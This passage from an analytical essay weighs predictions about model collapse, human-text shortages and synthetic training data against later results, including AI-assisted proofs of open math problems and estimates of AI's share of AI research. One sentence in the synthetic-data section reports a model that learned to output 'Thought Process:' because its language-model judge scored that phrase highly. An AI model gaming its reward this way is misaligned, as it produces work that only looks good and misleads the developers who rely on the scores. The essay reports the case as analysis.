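Another of Shumailov's 2023 remarks is hard to judge because it is ambiguous. He told Rao that collapse was happening in simple models and that "in more complicated models, it's 100 percent already happening as well". If he meant that larger models also degrade in a closed loop, later experiments with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters support him. If he meant that commercial models were already collapsing in 2023, there is no sign of it.

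He was more reassuring after the *Nature* paper came out. In Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs*, he says that collapse is unlikely to affect ordinary users, because large companies monitor their data and would notice problems early, but he expected trouble for people who build models on a smaller scale. His prediction about ordinary users has held up well. The one about smaller developers is plausible, but the benchmark record covers mostly the large companies.

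In their *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that training may get harder if developers have neither human data nor web pages from before the mass use of language models. This conditional forecast is easy to mistake for a prediction of decline. The researchers also suggested that companies that collected their data early would have an advantage.

Human text did become harder to get, though for a different reason. Jones (2024) reported in a *Nature* feature that website owners were blocking the programs that collect training data. In the best and most widely used web sources, the share of tokens behind such restrictions rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. This favours companies that already had the text. But anyone can download old crawls from Common Crawl, so newcomers can still get human-written web text from 2022.

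Shumailov pointed out to Rao that old crawls are limited because nobody could predict today's news from the news of the past 100 years. Technology, language and people's understanding of the issues have changed. This objection gets stronger every year, and high scores in mathematics don't resolve it.

The warnings have continued in a weaker form. Caswell (2026) writes in *The internet is full of AI slop* that AI text "might be poisoning the next ChatGPT", but also reports research suggesting that a tiny amount of human data may prevent collapse.

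### Forecasts of a shortage of human text

Other forecasters expected a shortage of human text to slow progress, whether or not AI text did any harm. When Epoch AI published its estimate that the supply would run out between 2026 and 2032, one of its researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, warned of "a serious bottleneck" (O'Brien, 2024, *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’*). He reasoned that developers who run short of data can't scale up their models efficiently, and that scaling had probably been the most important source of progress.

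It's too early to judge the predicted date, since the window runs to 2032, but the implied slowdown hasn't happened. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. In August 2025, Todd himself estimated that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they passed that score by the end of 2025.

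Not everyone was too pessimistic. Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for 2025 had a median of 40% for FrontierMath, almost exactly the actual score.

Besiroglu's reasoning could still be correct for pretraining on human text. It left out how much developers could gain in other ways, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Nicolas Papernot, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, told O'Brien that the field didn't necessarily need ever larger models. But he meant models specialised for particular tasks, and the recent gains came largely from general ones.

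Epoch AI also thought that paying millions of people to write training text was unlikely to be economical. This is compatible with AI companies' heavy use of paid experts, because those experts mostly supply problems, grading standards and training environments, which require far less text than a pretraining corpus.

Even Pablo Villalobos, who led the shortage estimate, didn't expect a crisis. He told Jones in December 2024 that he didn't think anyone at the large AI companies was panicking. Fortune (2025) quotes him as adding that at least they weren't emailing him about it.

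### Early bets on synthetic data

In April 2024, OpenAI and other companies were testing a method in which one model writes training data and another judges it. Researchers disagreed about whether it would work, according to infoDOCKET's *NY Times* (2024), a summary of a New York Times investigation. A person quoted there warned that models trained only on synthetic data "can get lost in the jungle".

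The method has worked, most convincingly when the judge is something other than a language model, such as a proof checker or a program that runs code. Developers have had more trouble when a language model does the judging. In one case, a model learned to answer "Thought Process:" because its judge gave that phrase high scores.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a middle position in May 2024. He said that quality is what matters, and that both human and synthetic data can be bad. He thought it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in. Later experiments support him on quality, since rephrased web pages and textbook-style text gave quite different results. His doubt about quantity is untested, as the K2-Horizon team made about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, 1% of the amount he mentioned.

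In Seetharaman's article, Ari Morcos, the founder of the data company DatologyAI, called the data shortage "a frontier research problem" and said there was no established way of dealing with it. A year later, his company published *BeyondWeb*, in which a mix with 40% synthetic text clearly beat web text alone. Morcos had a commercial interest in his view, but the result shows he was right to treat the shortage as a research problem rather than a fixed limit.

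Snoswell was right, and for roughly the reasons he gave. He argued that AI text would come from many different models and would accumulate alongside human text, as it did in the experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. He was less accurate in expecting AI text to become ever harder to identify, since the best commercial detectors still catch much of it.

### Open problems and the ceiling claim

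Hardly anyone has attached a date to the claim that AI cannot surpass human data by training on its own outputs, and Zenil gave none in his argument for it. The claim can still be tested, because a single counterexample would refute it.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath can't provide one, because people already knew the answers. Open problems are a better test.

Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd himself gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. These forecasts show how distant such results seemed, though neither was necessarily based on model collapse. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict such results, in July 2025.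 The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

By July, people using Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Under the conjecture, a map given by polynomials has an inverse also given by polynomials if a certain determinant of the map is a nonzero constant. A counterexample is easy to check by computing the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the check is quick and that a brute-force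 search would have been unlikely to find the counterexample.

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on November 20. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

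That proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within a day:

1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
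4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

These checks show that the hypothesis is true, but they don't explain why. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the proof run to more than 250,000 pages. The proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so humans supplied much of the material even though none had reached the result.

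### What produced the gains

The mathematics results show that language models can solve problems that people have not solved. The ceiling claim is narrower and concerns only what models can gain by training on model outputs. We would need to know how much that training contributed to these results before using them to refute the claim.

Todd attributes recent progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing power while a model works on a problem, and software that lets models act as agents. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, and pretraining now often includes model-written text. The last two make better use of an already trained model.

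All of these also benefit from growth in training compute, which O'Brien, citing Epoch AI, put at about fourfold a year. If that rate held, compute grew about 13-fold between the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam and Fable 5.2's.

People also contributed. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whom Torres summarises, wrote that Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis. The 377 results that OpenAI released in October came mostly from single prompts, so expert guidance during the work can explain little of them, though experts may have contributed a great deal to the model's training.

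Laboratories' disclosures about model-written data don't settle the matter. Close to half of K2-Horizon's main corpus is synthetic, as is about 30% of NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset. Both developers publish their methods in detail, but OpenAI has been much vaguer. In 2024, Altman said only that the company had experimented with "generating lots of synthetic data".

We couldn't learn much from the percentage of training data that is synthetic. DeepSeek's 800,000 distillation examples contain 4.3 billion tokens, only 0.03% of the number used to pretrain Llama 3, yet they greatly improved the models trained on them. A developer that lists its training data may also leave out text the model generates during reinforcement learning, since that text isn't part of a fixed dataset.

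Controlled experiments provide the missing evidence, though on smaller problems. R1-Zero's large gain in competition mathematics came from reinforcement learning on a single base model, so better pretraining data can't explain it. Sun and colleagues trained a small model to solve puzzles it had always failed, and better pretraining data can't explain that either. Training on checked outputs therefore very likely contributed to the results of 2026, but nobody has published a comparison that shows how much.

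Checked self-training clearly extends what models can do within a realistic number of attempts. Someone could still defend the ceiling by saying that a model trained only on human text would have found these proofs eventually, but with unlimited attempts, so would a program that types random characters. The claim of a ceiling is therefore meaningful only when the number of attempts is realistically limited.

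The 2026 results provide little evidence about whether self-training can improve a model in areas where answers can't be reliably checked, such as history or business strategy. They also don't show what happens when developers train on model output without selecting it.

### AI work on AI research

Results on model collapse don't limit what AI can contribute by researching training methods, so the question is how much it already contributes.

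In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Leading a quarter of the work doesn't make research a quarter faster. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. If the steps have to follow one another, then

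overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With s = 0.26 and k = 10, research goes 1.31 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the figure would be only 1.35. The true effect could be larger if Claude runs projects that nobody would otherwise have started, or smaller if experiments have to wait for computing power.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

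A steady trend is weaker evidence than it seems. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, researchers need to become more productive to keep the index rising at the same rate, and AI could be providing some of that increase in productivity.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different account in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). AI's contribution may have grown since the October report, or he may have been counting help that doesn't show up as a faster trend. The October report is the better evidence for the period it covers because it compares the company's progress with a measured trend.
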